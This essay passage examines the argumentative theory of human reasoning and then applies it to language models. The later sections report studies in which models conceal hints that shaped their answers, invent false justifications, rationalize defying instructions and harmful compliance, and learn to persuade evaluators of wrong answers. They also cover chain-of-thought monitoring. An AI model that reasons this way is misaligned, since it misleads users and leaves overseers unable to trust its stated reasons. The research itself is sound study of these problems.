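The share of people choosing an option also rose, by 17.5 percentage points on average, when the option fell in the middle of a range. Simonson expected this *compromise effect* to be stronger among students who might have to justify their choices, but the evidence for this was weaker. The effect was stronger among them in his pilot study, but not reliably so in the main one. Another group of students thought that a middle option was less likely to attract criticism but no easier to justify, and some called people who choose such options "wishy washy". So avoiding criticism is not quite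 the same aim as having a good argument, and a study that finds people avoiding criticism hasn't shown that they are choosing what they can best argue for.

### How well these effects have held up

The attraction effect seemed large and easy to replicate for many years, but *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) notes that recent research has raised doubts about its scope. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that the effect may depend on describing every feature with a number. People buying a television go to a shop and look at the screens rather than compare a picture quality of 7.3 with one of 8.8. Frederick and his colleagues knew of only five studies that had found the effect with more natural materials, and in their own experiments it generally disappeared when people could see or taste what they were choosing.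 In 2021, Anna Trendl and colleagues tested it with real films and found no effect.

The attraction effect still appears when options are described with numbers. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, found it under a range of conditions, though its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether the display used numbers or graphics. The journal had reviewed their plan before they collected the data, so they could not have chosen their analysis to suit the results. Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, also found the effect in choices between gambles, but it was smaller than earlier work had suggested and varied a great deal from person to person.

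This pattern fits the argumentative theory in one respect. Mercier and Sperber say that people fall back on reasons when their intuitions are weak, and they cite an early finding that people who know the products well, or read fuller descriptions of them, are less prone to the effect. A person is likely to have a weak intuition about a quality rating of 75 but a definite feeling about a film she has seen. But if the effect fades whenever people can examine what they are choosing, it matters less to someone who visits a flat before renting it.

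The effect also probably does not always come from reasons. Audrey Parrish and colleagues reported it in monkeys in 2015, and Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman had already found something like it in a slime mould choosing between foods. Since a slime mould cannot give reasons, some simpler process of comparison must be able to produce the effect, and the need to justify a choice may add to it in humans.

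Mercier and Sperber's explanation of sunk costs has a similar problem. They attribute people's reluctance to abandon a failing project to explicit reasons such as "do not waste", partly because earlier researchers had not found the same mistake in animals or young children. But in 2018, Brian Sweis and colleagues found that mice and rats, like humans, became less willing to give up on a reward the longer they had waited for it.

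Other evidence for reason-based choice has only partly replicated. In one problem that Mercier and Sperber discuss, people imagine that they have just taken a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and say whether they would take it again. Most would if they had won, because they could afford to lose half their winnings, and most would if they had lost, because they might recover the money. Yet most refuse if they don't know the result of the first gamble, apparently because neither reason is available. Ignazio Ziano and colleagues repeated this experiment with 890 people in 2021 and did not find the effect, though they did find it in a companion problem in which students decide whether to buy a holiday before they know if they have passed an exam.

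In 1993, Eldar Shafir described two parents in a custody dispute. One was average in every way. The other had a close relationship with the child and a high income, but also health problems and a job that required a lot of travel. When he asked people which parent should have custody, 64 per cent chose the second. When he asked others which parent should be denied custody, 55 per cent chose the second again. If the question had made no difference, the two figures would have added up to 100. Shafir argued that people look for reasons in favour when they are choosing and reasons against when they are rejecting, and the second parent offers more of both. *Accentuation and compatibility* describes a replication of all eight of his scenarios with 1,026 people, in which only two clearly produced the original result. A separate international project, Many Labs 2, failed to reproduce the custody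 result.

### Chocolates and posters

In the beer experiment, nobody knows which beer a particular student would have enjoyed more. Christopher Hsee's 1999 experiment, with one chocolate shaped like a cockroach and another shaped like a heart, comes closer to showing that people chose wrongly. The cockroach weighed two ounces and was worth $2, while the heart weighed half an ounce and was worth 50 cents. According to Mercier and Sperber, 68 per cent of the people who had to choose took the cockroach, although 54 per cent of those who rated the chocolates expected to enjoy the heart more.

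Different people made the choices and the ratings, so the results don't show any one person contradicting herself. But if the two groups were alike, no more than 46 per cent of the choosers would have expected to enjoy the cockroach more, so at least 22 per cent must have chosen it for some other reason. Mercier and Sperber think people find disgust at a shape hard to justify, while size and price are obvious reasons.

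Hsee, Zhang and colleagues found the same inconsistency more generally in *Lay Rationalism and Inconsistency between Predicted Experience and Decision*. People favour an option with better economic value, specifications or functions more often when they decide than when they predict what they will enjoy. Hsee and Zhang (2004) suggest, as a hypothetical example, that someone might take a tedious job at $70,000 over an interesting one at $60,000, even if the interesting job would make her happier overall. The same tendency could therefore reduce a person's happiness much more when she chooses a career than when she chooses a chocolate.

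These studies compare choices with what people expect to enjoy, and those expectations can be wrong. Timothy Wilson and his colleagues instead waited to see how people felt about their choices. In an earlier study, *Thinking too much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had 49 students judge strawberry jams. Those who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert tasters than those who didn't. But students may reasonably like jams that experts dislike, so the disagreement doesn't prove that they judged badly.

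In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) avoided this difficulty by using the students' own later opinions. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two were reproductions of paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then rated the posters and was unexpectedly offered whichever one she wanted to take home.

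Ninety-five per cent of the women who had not analysed their reasons took a painting, compared with 64 per cent of those who had. An experimenter telephoned most of the women 15 to 40 days later, and the first few after about six months. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it and how much money they would want for it. The women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied, by about half a standard deviation.

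Wilson and colleagues think some qualities are easier to put into words than others. The women wrote about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, while their reasons about the paintings were more evenly split. The women then adopted the opinions their reasons implied, but their usual taste returned over the following weeks.

This is a different kind of error from myside bias. Some women reasoned themselves out of their first preference, whereas myside bias would have led them to list the merits of the Monet and take it home. The argumentative theory can allow for this if the first preference was weak, and the effect was indeed concentrated among women who had taken few art courses. But the women had hardly any audience, since the experimenter told them they wouldn't have to hand in their reasons, threw the pages away and left the room while they chose.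 Either people prefer what they can defend even when nobody will ask them to, or they give too much weight to whatever they have just put into words.

One result fits the explanation less well. Wilson and colleagues expected dissatisfaction mainly among women who had switched to a humorous poster, but women who gave reasons and still took a painting were also less satisfied, on average, than those who took a painting without giving reasons. The groups are too small to settle this, since the experimenters reached only six of the women who had given reasons and chosen a humorous poster. There seems to be no published direct replication. Wilson and colleagues said that they were not attacking introspection in general, and that analysing one's reasons for liking a can opener, for example, would probably do no harm.

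### Choosing after a distraction

If reasoning can make a choice worse, people might do better to let their minds work on it unconsciously. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis gave participants lists of features of several flats or cars, one of which had more good features than the others. Some participants chose at once, some thought for a few minutes, and some spent those minutes on a distracting task. In several experiments, the distracted group chose best.

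Other researchers had trouble repeating this. A 2008 meta-analysis by Felix Acker found no reliable advantage for unconscious thought. Madelijn Strick, Dijksterhuis and colleagues did find one in a larger meta-analysis in 2011. But in 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no advantage in an experiment with 399 people, and showed that the earlier positive results came mostly from small samples.

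But Acker also found that people who thought for a few minutes did no better than people who chose at once. Mercier and Sperber find this striking because participants were given all the options and their merits, so reasoning should have helped. The task was odd, though, because participants usually had to think about the features from memory, and the experimenters decided which flat was best by counting its good points. Someone who cares most about quiet might sensibly have chosen a different flat.

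### Answering to others and to oneself

Having to answer to someone can make thinking better or worse. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before they have formed an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy and cares more about how they reached the decision than about the result. People tend to agree with the audience when they know its views, and to defend what they have done when they have already committed themselves.

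So the woman with the job offer might benefit from knowing she will have to explain her decision to a fair-minded friend who knows both cities, if she hasn't made up her mind. If she has already told everyone she is going, the same conversation may only make her more certain.

Even a suitable audience doesn't guarantee a good choice. Simonson's students knew in advance that they might have to justify their choices, and most could not have known which beer their classmates preferred, but they became more susceptible to the attraction effect. Extra effort helps people avoid only the mistakes they can recognise, and Lerner and Tetlock accept that accountability can strengthen a bias when the biased choice looks easiest to justify.

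Thinking about regret might help people choose better. In 2013, Connolly and Reb, with Edgar Kausel, published two experiments in which a prompt to think about regret eliminated the attraction effect. The first had 62 participants and the second had 242. In the second, the need to justify a choice to others did not reduce the effect and may have increased it.

The prompt's success gives some support to the planner view, since a person who imagines regret is thinking about how the choice will turn out for her. But the participants needed the prompt, and if explicit reasoning were mainly for planning one's own life, we would expect people to think of future regret without it.

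To support their theory, Mercier and Sperber also cite studies showing that people rely more on reasons when they know their decision will become public or when they are giving advice. People rely on reasons less when choosing for someone else, according to Mercier and Sperber because they then have less need to justify themselves. That explanation seems strained, because a person who chooses a flat for her brother can expect him to ask why.

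### Where deliberation helps

Some of the clearest evidence that deliberation helps concerns beliefs. In an experiment published in 2020 by Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook, 1,635 people judged whether political news headlines were accurate, first in a hurry and then with time to reconsider, as in Bago and De Neys's studies of the bat-and-ball puzzle. After thinking, they believed false headlines less and true ones about as much as before. They did not become more inclined to believe headlines that suited their politics, though they should have if they had used the time to defend their side.

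In the same year, Lisa Fazio found that asking people to explain how they knew a headline was true or false made them less willing to share false ones. Giving reasons helped here, although it had hurt with posters. One difference is that a headline is true or false regardless of how the reader feels about it, and the reasons for doubting it are usually easy to put into words.

These results are consistent with both theories. The readers were alone and became more accurate, as the planner view predicts. But a headline is a message from somebody else, and according to the argumentative theory, reasoning evolved partly to judge such messages. A better test of the planner view would be whether time to think also makes people doubt their own false beliefs.

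In 2007, Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff looked for a link between good reasoning and how people's lives go. They gave adults from varied backgrounds seven tests of decision making, which measured, for example, whether people changed their answers when only the wording of a question changed, whether they could ignore sunk costs and whether they could judge how much they knew. Participants also reported which bad outcomes on a list they had experienced, from missing a flight to spending a night in jail. Those who did better on the tests reported fewer bad outcomes, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability and social background.

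In 2018, Parker and colleagues reported that people's scores on such tests at 19 were related to their scores at 30, so the skill seems to last. It is less clear that the skill keeps people out of jail. A cautious or patient person might do well on the tests and also avoid trouble without deliberating much. The tests also don't record how people reached their answers. Wilson and colleagues could reply that a person may be very consistent about money and still choose the wrong poster because she reasoned about the choice.

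None of this would surprise Mercier and Sperber, who accept that better decisions are usually easier to justify. They add that people inherit many of their reasons from a culture that has already discarded some of the bad ones. They also acknowledge that the research may make reasoning look worse than it is, because journals are more likely to publish demonstrations of error than reports of success. But they insist that reasoning favours the option that is easier to justify even when that option is the worse one, however rare such cases may be.

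### Choices that last for years

Nearly all the experiments on choice took minutes and concerned beer, chocolate or imaginary flats. The poster study followed people for longer than most, but only for a few weeks in the case of most of the women. The planner view is about plans that take years, and Evans was thinking of decisions with serious consequences when he argued that people adapted reasoning to private use. Deliberation could be useless for picking posters but valuable for changing careers, where there are more steps to work out and more time to notice a mistake. It could also do more harm there, since a person who acts on a weak reason can be stuck with the choice for years.

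A few studies have followed people's real plans. In 1975, Michael Hoyt and Irving Janis tested the kind of balance sheet that Ellsworth was filling in when she wanted more pluses on one side. Women who had signed up for an early-morning exercise class listed the gains and losses they expected from it. Over the following weeks, they attended more often than women who had filled in a sheet on another subject. They had already chosen the class, so the balance sheet helped them keep to their choice rather than make it, as Frankish's account of private argument would predict.

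Much more research concerns plans of the form "if it is seven o'clock on Monday, then I will go for a run." In 2006, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that making such plans had a medium to large effect on whether people reached their goals. Results outside the laboratory vary. Katherine Milkman and colleagues found in 2011 that asking employees to write down a date and time for a flu vaccination raised the proportion who got one by about four percentage points, while Mariana Carrera and colleagues found in 2018 that a similar exercise did not get people to the gym more often. These plans are simpler than the ones Rolls describes. They tie an action to a cue so that the person doesn't have to deliberate when the moment comes, and they don't help the person judge whether running is a good goal.

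The economist Steven Levitt set up a website where people who couldn't decide whether to make a change, such as leaving a job or a partner, could flip a virtual coin. In results published in 2021, people whose toss favored the change were more likely to make it, and six months later they were happier than those whose toss favored leaving things as they were. This suggests that people who have thought about a major change and are still undecided stay put too often, perhaps because staying is easier to justify. But the participants were volunteers who reported their own happiness, and many never answered the later surveys.

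To close the gap, researchers could recruit several thousand people who have a job offer in another city and haven't decided whether to take it. They would ask each person which way she leans, what she wants from the next five years and whose approval matters to her. They would also ask some of the friends and relatives she names which choice they would find easier to accept. Then they would randomly assign participants to write out reasons for and against moving, to work through step by step what would happen if they moved or stayed, or to decide as they normally would. Over the next five years, the researchers would record how satisfied people were, how far they had got towards the goals they named, and what other people thought of their decision.

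The most informative participants would be those whose own goals favoured one choice while their friends would more readily accept the other. If writing out reasons moved them towards the choice their friends would accept, and they were later worse off even after counting any gain in reputation, the argumentative theory would have passed a hard test. If it moved them towards their own goals and they did better, the planner view would have the evidence it now lacks. Results from the group that worked through the consequences would show whether planning without weighing reasons works as well or better. For people who remained undecided, a coin toss like Levitt's could make the choice, letting the researchers estimate how each option turns out when nobody has reasoned their way to it.

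## What a language model's written reasoning is trained to do

Nobody can observe what natural selection rewarded while human reasoning evolved, so Mercier and Sperber infer it from how people reason now. Developers of a language model, a program that learns to produce text, choose much of what its training rewards. Researchers can therefore start from the reward and check whether the model's reasoning has the features that such a reward should produce.

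A language model's written reasoning is its *chain of thought*, the working it writes before it gives its answer. On the bat-and-ball puzzle, a model might call the ball's price *x*, write that *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, solve for *x* and then answer "5 cents". Systems called *reasoning models* write long chains of thought. A chain of thought resembles explicit reasoning because it sets out reasons for a conclusion. This comparison doesn't require the model to be conscious of those reasons.

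A chain of thought is *faithful* to the extent that it reports the factors that produced the answer. If the woman with the job offer wanted the job because her interviewer reminded her of a teacher, her list of pros and cons was unfaithful, even if it was sensible. Faithful reasoning can also be bad, since a model may accurately report a foolish reason.

### Imitation, checked answers and approval

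A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that modern AI mostly draws on this process, and that later training brings out what the model can do. Prediction favours a chain of thought that resembles what a person would write. People's written explanations mostly make a case for a conclusion and leave out how the writer came to believe it. Imitating them should therefore produce tidy justifications, perhaps with human biases, but also some useful working, because people write out sums and proofs too.

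Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many responses and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often score the answer automatically. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o-series models to produce a long chain of thought before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that such training usually shapes the reasoning only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. Training on checked answers should therefore favour reasoning that helps the model get things right, but it gives the model no incentive to make every step valid or to mention everything that influenced it.

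No program can check whether advice about a job offer is good, so for tasks like that developers use *approval*, a score from a person or another model. An evaluator who can't tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one will reward both, so approval should favour persuasion as well as quality. Of the three pressures, approval is most like the one that Mercier and Sperber think shaped human reasoning.

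The predictions overlap, so the evidence is hard to interpret. If a model chooses an answer because of a clue and then gives a respectable academic reason for it, any of the three pressures could be responsible. Human explanations rarely mention such clues, a program that checks answers doesn't score whether the model mentions them, and an evaluator may prefer the respectable reason.

### Hints that models use and don't mention

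In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models a series of examples in which the right answer was always A, and then a new question. The models became more likely to choose A, and their explanations supported that answer without mentioning the pattern.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

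The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models often made up false justifications, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that they mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. The reward depended on the answer, so it gave the models no reason to mention the hint or to invent a justification. They may have produced the justifications by imitating people, who usually explain an exam answer by writing about the subject of the question.

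Young repeated the hint test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. Among the answers that a hint changed, the share that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across the models, so the low rates for Claude and DeepSeek R1 are not typical of all reasoning models. The share was 53.9 per cent, one of the lowest, for hints in which somebody's opinion pointed to an answer. How a model was trained predicted its rate better than its size did, but with 12 models from nine developers it is hard to say which part of the training mattered.

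These percentages also depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. In earlier work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other measures of faithfulness. For example, an expert's opinion might lead a model to examine option B more closely, find a real reason for B and write it down. The chain of thought would leave out the expert, but the reason it gives would still have helped to produce the answer.

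Whether a model mentions a hint may also depend on whether the hint helps or harms its answer. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent, the kind of difference that a single overall rate hides.

### Rationalization without hints

Models also justify answers inconsistently when the prompt contains no planted clue. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. In each pair, the correct answer to one question is yes and to the other is no.

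Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and also when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. In one response to the first question, it correctly reasoned that a river in the northern hemisphere can't be south of a place in the southern hemisphere. With the question reversed, it wrote that "south of" can't be meaningfully applied to places on different continents. Each argument looks plausible on its own, but the two are inconsistent.

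Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (text prediction only) | 3.25% |
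| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning model) | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

These models are now old, but comparing them is useful. Llama 3.1 was trained only to predict text and still rationalized, so imitation alone can produce rationalization. The tuned Llama rationalized slightly less, which counts against attributing the whole effect to training for approval. But the two Llamas are different versions, so tuning may not be the only cause of the difference. The reasoning models, which were trained on checked answers, did best.

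The unfaithful pairs could have an explanation other than rationalization, since rewording a question might make a model recall different facts. On a typical model, only the stated facts changed in about half of the unfaithful pairs, but in about 18 per cent the model gave the same facts and switched its argument. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that they could partly predict a model's lean towards yes or no from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning.

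Claude 3.7 Sonnet had slightly more unfaithful pairs when its reasoning could be up to 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text) long than when the limit was 1,024. With the smaller limit, it often wrote that it lacked the information to answer, but with the larger one it sometimes went on to invent reasons for yes or no.

Arcuschin and colleagues also examined correct answers to 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. One problem asked for which whole numbers *n* an equation has a solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried a single case for *n* = 2, found that it failed, and claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. It had shown no such examination, but its answer was right, so a program that checked only the answer would have given it full marks.

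In all three pairs of models that the researchers compared, the reasoning model took fewer such shortcuts than its ordinary counterpart, by about 17 percentage points overall, even though training on checked answers might be expected to encourage them. A reward that ignores the quality of the steps may still improve that quality if sound steps lead to right answers more often than unsound ones do.

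### When the written steps do any work

A model that can't solve a problem in one go may succeed if it writes down an intermediate result and uses it in the next step. Training on checked answers will then favour writing down intermediate results. The model may also do this on easy problems, where it doesn't help.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced a simple way to detect this. The researchers cut off a chain of thought after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. If the answer had stopped changing halfway through, the second half was probably *post hoc*, meaning it came after the answer was settled.

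In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) instead measured the probability the model gave each answer after every reasoning step. The model typically went through several temporary guesses and then settled sharply on one answer, often within a single step. This happened well before the reasoning ended, and the remaining steps did not change the probability.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) gives two examples. One model had to find which of five runners had the highest average speed. After its first step, it gave the right answer a probability of 97 per cent. It then wrote ten more steps, all arithmetically correct, and concluded that the runner was Evelyn. Another model gave the right option in a physics question a probability of at least 89 per cent throughout 15 steps, even though its written calculation arrived at 0.5 metres per second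 instead of the correct 1.58.

The physics calculation can't have been the source of the model's confidence. The case of the runners is less clear. A careful person with a strong hunch about Evelyn would still do the sums, and would revise the hunch if they contradicted it. The model's answer stayed the same, but every step supported it, so we can't tell what the model would have done if one of the steps hadn't.

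Researchers can test whether a model's final answer depends on its chain of thought by introducing an error into the chain and seeing whether the answer changes. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) identifies a problem with this method. A model that reads a finished chain of thought tends to repeat whatever answer the chain states outright, such as "the answer is 12". If an experimenter corrupts an early step but leaves that statement unchanged, the model may still answer 12, even if it needed the early step to solve the problem originally. The test would then wrongly suggest that the step didn't matter.

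*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates how much each step in a chain of thought affects the answer by having the model continue from that point many times. Its hypothesis is that hard problems should produce more steps that affect the answer, because on easy ones the model would reach the answer without them. When the prompt contained a hint, the model mostly wrote chains of thought in which no step made much difference.

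Hint experiments therefore tend to test models on problems where they least need written reasoning, so a low rate in such an experiment is little evidence about how they reason on problems they could not solve without writing. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) supports this. The researchers used a model's internal activity before it had written anything to predict whether it would use a hint, and did so about as well as another model that had read the whole chain of thought.

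Post hoc reasoning can still be faithful, because a model might settle on an answer for a good reason and then report that reason accurately. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models that strongly favoured an answer from the start mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Their reasoning was more likely to be unfaithful when their initial preference was weak.

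If training on checked answers preserves written reasoning only because it is useful, models should write less of it as they become able to do more without it. An OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra seems to support this. Inc. Russia reports that newer models can increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out the intermediate steps in detail. OpenAI also attributes the change to the models' design and training and to the wish to cut computing costs, so greater ability is only part of the explanation.

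### Reasons for doing what training rewarded

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to give one kind of answer and then instructed it to give the opposite kind. In one task, the model advised people choosing between a reward now and a larger one later. For each training question, it wrote 16 responses, each containing reasoning and a recommendation. A program gave a response one point for recommending the immediate reward and none for recommending the later one. Training then made the model more likely to write responses like its highest-scoring one and less likely to write responses like its lowest-scoring one.

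During testing, the researchers gave the model a "constitution", a list of principles that in this case favoured long-term benefit. With each round of training, the model followed the constitution less and increasingly twisted its principles to support the immediate reward. In one response, it dismissed the later reward, writing "I may not even need it in a year". Models trained to prefer either safe or risky options likewise found reasons to defy instructions that favoured the opposite. When the researchers rewarded a model for complying with harmful requests, it came to argue that complying was consistent with a constitution that stressed safety.

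Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning and distinguish it from unfaithfulness. Someone who searches only for reasons to take the money now and accurately reports that search is faithful but biased.

Howe and Carroll measured motivated reasoning by having another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers scored 50 responses by hand and came within one point of Gemini on 46 of them. But Gemini was shown the constitution, and its scores rose as the tested model's obedience fell, so the scores may partly reflect disobedience. The main version of the test also asked the tested model for what it thought was the right answer before it went through the principles, which may have encouraged it to defend that answer. When Howe and Carroll removed that request, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly.

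Each experiment used one small model and ran once. Every training example pushed the model in the same direction, which is unlikely when a company trains a product. The tasks were also easy enough for the model to answer without writing out any steps, and Howe and Carroll suggest that motivated reasoning might be rarer when the steps are necessary.

Still, researchers know what the reward was in this case. In the tasks about money and risk, the program scored only the recommendation and the format, so giving a persuasive reason did not raise a model's score. The model wrote justifications anyway, and they sometimes persuaded a small model that was checking whether the first model had followed its instructions.

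The tendency may have come from earlier training. Llama 3 8B Instruct had already learned from human text and from approval. When it had to connect its trained answer to instructions that clashed with it, a justification was probably the most natural text to produce. Models may not simply copy human bias, though. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning with models that had no assigned personality, and the models did not appear to reason as people do. They may have had no side to defend, whereas the people in those studies had one and Howe and Carroll gave their model one.

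### Approval and the hidden draft

The best-known evidence that training on human approval rewards persuasion comes from a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues. They trained models on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to judge whether the models' answers were right. Training made the models better at convincing people, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming problems. The study used models that are now old and evaluators who had little time, so its numbers don't describe current products, but the same mechanism can operate whenever evaluators make mistakes.

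This evidence concerns answers. Whether approval also shapes the chain of thought depends partly on whether the evaluator reads it. OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September 2026 under which automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If graders read the reasoning, training would favour reasoning that looks good to them, and developers could learn less from that reasoning about what the model is doing.

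In some of the training for recent OpenAI models, graders saw the reasoning by accident. OpenAI's analysis presents evidence that the mistake did not make the models' reasoning less informative, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. OpenAI's earlier *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning, at the scale the company then used, did not seem to make reasoning much less informative. OpenAI's models have since changed a great deal, and the company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it tests for the problem during training.

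Hiding the reasoning from graders removes the direct reward for persuasive reasoning, but an indirect one may remain. Mercier and Sperber expect even private thought to be one-sided, because it prepares people to argue. Similarly, if graders reward persuasive answers, training will favour hidden reasoning that helps produce them. That reasoning might include explicit discussion of what graders would like to hear, or just arguments for one side.

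Young's results suggest that hidden reasoning is at least more candid than the answers. By a keyword count, models acknowledged a hint in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. Another possible explanation is that final answers are short and omit most of the working. An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by asking for longer answers and checking whether they mention the hint along with the other details.

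### How far the comparison with evolution goes

Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) apply the argumentative theory to language models in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*. They observe that people write down their arguments and explanations, but seldom the inferences by which they recognise a face or sense that a proof is wrong. They argue that a model trained on this record learns only the part of human reason that justifies, and that tuning it by approval then leads it to argue for whatever its user already thinks. They call the result a "sophist", something that produces conviction without knowledge, and say that a chain of thought is not a check on it because it is only more text from the same source.

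They present this part of their paper as conjecture and propose a remedy based on a memory system sold by the employer of two of the four authors. The argument about the written record has some force, but people also write down calculations, computer programs and corrections of their own mistakes, and training on checked answers rewards models for using these well. Arcuschin and colleagues found the least rationalization in models with such training, which would be surprising if written reasoning served only to convince. Chuma and colleagues accept that written reasoning helps models by storing intermediate results.

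Unfaithful reasoning need not be an attempt to persuade, either. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) separates reasoning that justifies an answer already chosen from reasoning that has gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. Some of the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested gave identical reasoning for two opposite questions and then failed to reverse their answer. This looks like a mistake, since a model trying to convince somebody would have done better to change the argument.

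Training also preserves features of a response that didn't help earn the reward. Howe and Carroll's method reinforced the model's best response as a whole, including any sentences that had nothing to do with its score. Natural selection also has by-products, but biologists can look at how a trait persists over many generations and in changing conditions before they decide what it is for. A model may go through only a few rounds of training on a given task, so a feature of its reasoning is weaker evidence of what the training favoured.

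Outsiders know only in outline how companies reward their models, but Howe and Carroll set the reward themselves. Their model argued like an advocate although no one had rewarded it for advocacy in that task. If the model's habit came from human writing, the result does not explain where the human habit came from. But it does show that one-sided reasons can appear whenever a reasoner has a fixed conclusion and has to write something in its support. This is also a reason for caution about Mercier and Sperber's method, because the appearance of one-sided reasons in people is not enough to show that selection favoured persuasion.

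Finally, people who argue face listeners with interests of their own. In Mercier and Sperber's account, these listeners became harder to fool as speakers became more persuasive. During training, a grader scores a model's outputs, but the grader improves only when developers improve it. When a model writes a chain of thought, it has no listener. According to Chuma and colleagues, a user who consults a model tuned for approval also lacks the opponent she would need, because the model tends to take her side. She gets "one side, supplied with fluent reasons", without anyone who wants to find fault with those reasons.

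## Whether argument between models improves their answers

A second model might be the opponent that such a user lacks. If the argumentative theory applies to language models, they should notice more mistakes in others' reasoning than in their own, and gain more from arguing with models that disagree than from rechecking their own work. Neither is guaranteed, because models did not evolve to argue, though they may have learned people's habits of argument from human writing.

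### Mistakes in a model's own text

In the selective laziness experiment, people often rejected their own bad arguments when they thought a stranger had written them. Tsui (2025) ran a similar test on language models in *Self-Correction Bench*. A chat model works from a transcript that labels each message as the user's or the model's. Tsui planted a mistake, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and let the model continue. The 2,047 problems ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics.

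Fourteen models with no special training in reasoning had an average "blind spot" of 64.5 per cent, meaning that their accuracy fell by that proportion when a mistake was in their own reply rather than in a user's message. For example, a model that reached the right answer in 80 per cent of cases after a user's mistake would do so in about 28 per cent after making the same mistake itself. Lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, because the mistakes were identical.

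But the labels also changed whether the model was starting a new reply. A model starts one after a user's message, which is a natural place to correct somebody, whereas after a mistake in its own reply it may just stop writing. Tsui accepts that the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of who seemed to have made the mistake.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, left a mistake in the model's reasoning and added an exact copy of it, labelled as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. They asked the model to check the reasoning, and compared the results with a version that had no copy. They tested 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 problems in each. In ten combinations, at least one label reliably made the model more likely to reject the mistake openly, and the best label raised the rate by 23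 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the mistakes in its own reasoning about one set of logic puzzles, but it rejected 93 per cent of them when they also appeared as a user's message.

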